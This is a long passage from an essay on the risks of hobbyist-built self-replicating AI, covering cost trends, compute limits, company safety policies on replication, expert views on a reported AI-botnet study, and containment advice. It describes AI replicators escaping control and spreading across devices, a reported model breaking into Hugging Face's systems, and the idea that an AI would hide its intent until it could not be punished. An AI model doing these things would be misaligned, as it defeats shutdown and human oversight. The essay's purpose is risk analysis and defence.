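Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses a threefold gain per year in an example. The other rates are increasingly generous assumptions. If home computers also became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, the pace that Shulman and Bostrom reported, the wait for GPT-4 at the lowest rate would fall from eight years to six.

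These waits are short because the gains multiply each year, so even a factor of 6,700 is soon covered. But there are several reasons to doubt them. If we count from GPT-4's release in 2023, gains of 60 times a year would have put it within a hobbyist's reach in 2025, and gains of 16 times a year in 2026, yet no hobbyist appears to have managed it. The two fastest rates are therefore hard to believe, at least for somebody starting from nothing on one card.

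A slower rate would still have to continue for years. Efficiency that triples every year improves about 6,600-fold in eight years. Better code could supply a factor of two at most, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from methods that need less arithmetic. Some of the savings also depend on large models. The Qwen Team's small models were cheaper to train because they learned from its large ones, which somebody had already paid to train. A method that saves a lot in a giant training run may also save much less in a small one.

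Anyone can already download GLM-5.2, which is far more capable than GPT-4. A hobbyist who spent a year training the equivalent of GPT-4 in 2034 would therefore end up with a worse model than one that was free in 2026. Falling training costs add little to the danger while developers keep publishing weights. They would matter much more if developers stopped, because a ban on publishing new models would then hold hobbyists back only while training stayed expensive.

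### Could limits on computing make things worse?

The usual proposal for keeping dangerous AI out of amateur hands is to limit how much computing anyone may use. The forum post *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger* argues that such limits could backfire, though its author calls the post controversial and not very well researched.

The post starts by observing that a bigger brain does not always make a smarter animal, since apes seem smarter than elephants. It treats intelligence as skill at abstraction, which means replacing many details with a simpler pattern that captures what matters. Finding good abstractions is hard, so an animal or a company that can simply grow has little reason to look for them. One that reaches a hard limit on its size while facing new problems has to find them. The post suggests that human intelligence developed this way, because hip size limited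 head size.

Computing costs AI companies money, but so far they have been able to grow by buying more. The post's example of a hard limit is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered models costing over $100 million and trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The author thinks that if it had become law, companies would have worked harder on better abstractions, which might have removed the weak spots that now keep AI from improving itself rapidly.

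This argument is not convincing for hobbyists. They have always faced a hard limit on compute, about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP a year today and far less in the past, and it has not led them to AGI. Scarcity gives people a reason to look for an efficient method but not the means to find one, since the search may require a great many experiments. The bill is also a weak example because it would have imposed safety duties on large models without limiting their size.

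The argument works better as a warning about professionals than about hobbyists. A strict limit would lead thousands of skilled researchers, with far more computing power than any amateur, to study how much a small computer can do. If they found ways to make it do much more and published them, every hobbyist could use them. A limit would still slow the development of the largest models, so whether it would do more harm than good depends on how much more efficient AI can become and whether the researchers could keep their methods secret. The post offers no evidence on either question.

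### Others would get there first

Hobbyists are competing with organizations that have far more resources of every kind. One reply to Bergal is that a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, and one of them probably will. Things would then quickly get either much better or much worse, and either way a hobbyist who built AGI later would make little difference.

The same commenter allows two exceptions. Somebody might discover an easy way to build AGI when powerful hardware was already widespread and fail to keep it secret, so that many people could build it almost at once. Or governments might hold back the leading developers for a while as the computing power available to everyone else kept growing. Both exceptions matter for hobbyists because the professionals would have lost their usual head start.

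Another commenter objects that the first AGI might not be so decisive, and imagines one system that costs $10 billion to run, 100 slightly weaker ones at $100 million each, and a million weaker still at $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, so the cheap systems could together match or exceed the best one. This assumes that good systems are expensive to run. If running them is cheap compared with developing them, people will mostly run copies of the best system they can get, and it matters most who controls those copies. Today's models look more like the second case because their weights cost almost nothing to copy, although running a large model still takes expensive hardware.

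An amateur is also unlikely to find a major shortcut that professionals have missed. Amateurs tend to do best in subjects that few others are studying, and thousands of well-paid people study how to train AI more cheaply. Far fewer study self-replicating language models, which may be why Hintze could do original work with one graphics card. But a discovery about how models reproduce would not necessarily show anyone how to make them intelligent.

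A replicator that did get out would face defenders with better models than its own, ahead by about ten months if the estimates of the open-weight lag are right. The more machines it took over, the more people would have a reason to look for it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, expects the future internet to be a complex ecology of attacking and defending AI agents, in which some replicators find niches beyond human control and people may need to release agents of their own. A hobbyist's replicator would be one of the weaker agents in that ecology.

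The defenders' advantage matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. A catastrophe would probably require breaking into well-protected systems, where the advantage should help a lot. It helps much less with cheap household devices, because a ten-month lead doesn't protect owners who never install updates. Mirai's opponents were far more intelligent than it was, but it survived for years because nobody repaired the cameras.

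A clumsy outbreak might do some good by making people take the danger seriously, though it would be better to learn that lesson in a simulator. One commenter on Bergal's post doubts that a severe enough warning will come, because an AI clever enough to do serious damage would also be clever enough to wait until people could no longer punish it. That is a good point about very capable systems, but a weak replicator could not plan so carefully, so if hobbyists do cause trouble, the first outbreaks may well be visible.

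### Is replication the right danger line?

AI companies have also changed their views on whether self-replication, which they call autonomous replication and adaptation, is worrying in itself.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 made early signs that a model could replicate itself a trigger for its third level of safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, which called for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but did not automatically require them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, and mentioned replication only as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. The July 2026 version has four thresholds, none of them for replication: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with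 new kinds, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and AI that automates research.

Anthropic says that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed the abilities it first considered required the third level. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on LessWrong, complains that the company did not explain its reasoning. The complaint is at least partly right, because Anthropic's record of changes to the policy gives the conclusion without the evidence an outsider would need to check it.

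OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed replication as a research category, a label for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The distinction matters because, under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold in a tracked category cannot be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development.

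*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of OpenAI's revised framework, argues for tracking replication at the top level. As the review reads it, OpenAI doesn't consider replication worrying enough unless someone can identify a specific risk that comes with it. The review argues that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially when the danger is an AI acting by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another forum post, says the research categories seem good.

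OpenAI's position may change again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a risk tier for loss of control. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

Part of this dispute arises because people use replication tests both to rule out danger and to prove it. The tests are good for ruling it out, because a model that can't keep a copy of itself running elsewhere can't do much harm on its own once it has left its developer's computers. But a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since an ordinary programmer can also rent a computer and install software on it, and those skills alone aren't enough to cause a catastrophe.

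Palisade's results make the test less useful for ruling out danger, because some leading models can now copy themselves, though nobody has shown that a copy could support itself for months. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, reports a warning that we are rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI. That warning goes well beyond the experiment, which Palisade could end by switching off four rented machines. Still, the critics are right that an AI's ability to copy itself removes one of the simplest remedies if it misbehaves, and a company could reasonably want extra safeguards for that reason alone.

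For a hobbyist, these policies are mainly useful as evidence of what two well-informed companies believe. Both seem to regard copying as less dangerous than what a capable model might do with its copies. But both also have a commercial interest in having fewer reasons to delay a release, so their judgment should not count as neutral.

### How experts received Anthropic's report

In October 2026, a study by Zhou and Freeman projected that small models could become able to replicate by themselves by the end of the year. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year or sooner. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the study seemed to be the first attempt to explain how that might happen. The study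 raised the possibility that replicators could move into data centres to grow faster, but did not demonstrate it.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News (*Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, 2026) that running a small model on cheap TVs does not amount to a security crisis, and that he detected more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration." Anthropic's own measurements support his first point, since 15 TV boxes working together needed about 17 minutes to write a paragraph.

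The second point is harder to judge. Anthropic filed to go public soon after the study appeared, as Engadget notes, and AI companies have often advertised their products by stressing how dangerous they could be. Chris Canal of EquiStamp thinks it more likely that the companies worry about one another, since each knows how strong the incentive is to release the best model quickly and expects its rivals to feel it too. Canal would have started to be seriously concerned around the summer of 2027, so he found Anthropic's date only a little early.

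Michael Bailey, who worked on the Mirai study, expects self-replicating models to arrive but thinks Anthropic used the term loosely. Anthropic's system split one model across many devices, whereas a worm puts a complete copy of itself on each. He compares the likely result to a dropper, a program that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Most devices would hold only a small coordinating program that took instructions from elsewhere in the network.

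Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reproduction. If 15 boxes together run a model that sets up the same model on another 15, the group has reproduced, although no single box has. But Anthropic did not show a group doing this, and the flaw that let its agents into each simulated device was trivial, so Bailey's criticism of the evidence stands. He also says an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its behavior as some worms do. That seems too strong, because an agent can change what it does by rewriting its harness or its notes.

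Bailey mainly predicts that AI will change the economics of attack and defense without producing new kinds of attack. In the sum at the start, that could raise the number of projects and the chance of spread but leave the harm per outbreak about the same. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, both about how an outbreak would start and about how long it would last. He pointed to a worm that could improvise ways into devices as it spread and might have no single place where anyone could shut it down.

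Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read the study as a hypothetical, not a prediction. She thought the scenario was sensible to consider after three months of revelations about rogue AI, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is, only that the probability is neither zero nor one. Every row of the catastrophe table is consistent with that.

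### What a hobbyist can do

A hobbyist can't measure these chances either, but can reduce them, often with little effort. The chance of release is the easiest to reduce. A downloaded model doesn't need the internet, so the whole experiment can run on an offline computer. Someone who only wants to watch evolution can use a simulated machine like Tierra's, whose programs can't run directly on a real processor. If the programs have to run as real code, they should run in a sandbox like Hintze's, with no access to the network or to other files. The computer should hold no passwords, payment details or keys to online accounts, since an agent that finds them might use them.

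The hobbyist can lower the chance of spread by capping the number of copies, the number of generations and the money they may spend. The cap has to be outside the programs that reproduce, because selection favors any copy that has lost a limit written into its own code, much as it favored those of Hintze's models that had lost two of their settings. It also helps if copies need something that only the hobbyist's computer provides, as Hintze's models needed the box. For an agent that rents its model, a prepaid account with no automatic top-up does the same.

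Harm per outbreak depends partly on what the programs evolved to do, so a hobbyist should reward harmless skills, such as catching falling blocks. It also depends on how quickly people respond. The hobbyist should work out and test a way to stop every copy before starting the first one. If a copy does get out, the hobbyist should immediately tell the owners of the affected networks and explain how the program works, even if this is embarrassing. In 1988, sites that had disconnected from the network had trouble learning how to remove the Morris worm.

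Publishing a working replicator increases the number of projects, because anyone who downloads it can start another, perhaps with less care. A hobbyist can describe the design and results without releasing ready-to-run code.

The sensible precaution against catastrophe is to keep the replicator no more capable than the experiment requires. An experiment on copying errors, for example, needs only a tiny model. A replicator should not be able to retrain itself or switch to a newer model without a person's approval. Nobody can say whether these limits lower the chance of catastrophe from a billionth to a trillionth, but they remove the most plausible ways for a weak program to become a strong one.

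If these steps led every hobbyist to cut both the chance of release and the chance of spread from 1% to 0.1%, there would be one outbreak a century in the invented example instead of one a year. But if one hobbyist in ten ignored the advice, that group would still cause an outbreak about every ten years, and probably more often, because people who ignore such advice are likely to have been careless to begin with.

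Reducing the danger from careless hobbyists requires making machines harder to break into. Bailey told Engadget that the right response to AI worms is mostly what security experts have long recommended: installing updates, isolating devices from one another and using good passwords. The United Kingdom has banned easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected devices. Hobbyists in any country can change the passwords on their own cameras and update their own routers, which also makes other people's replicators less likely to spread.
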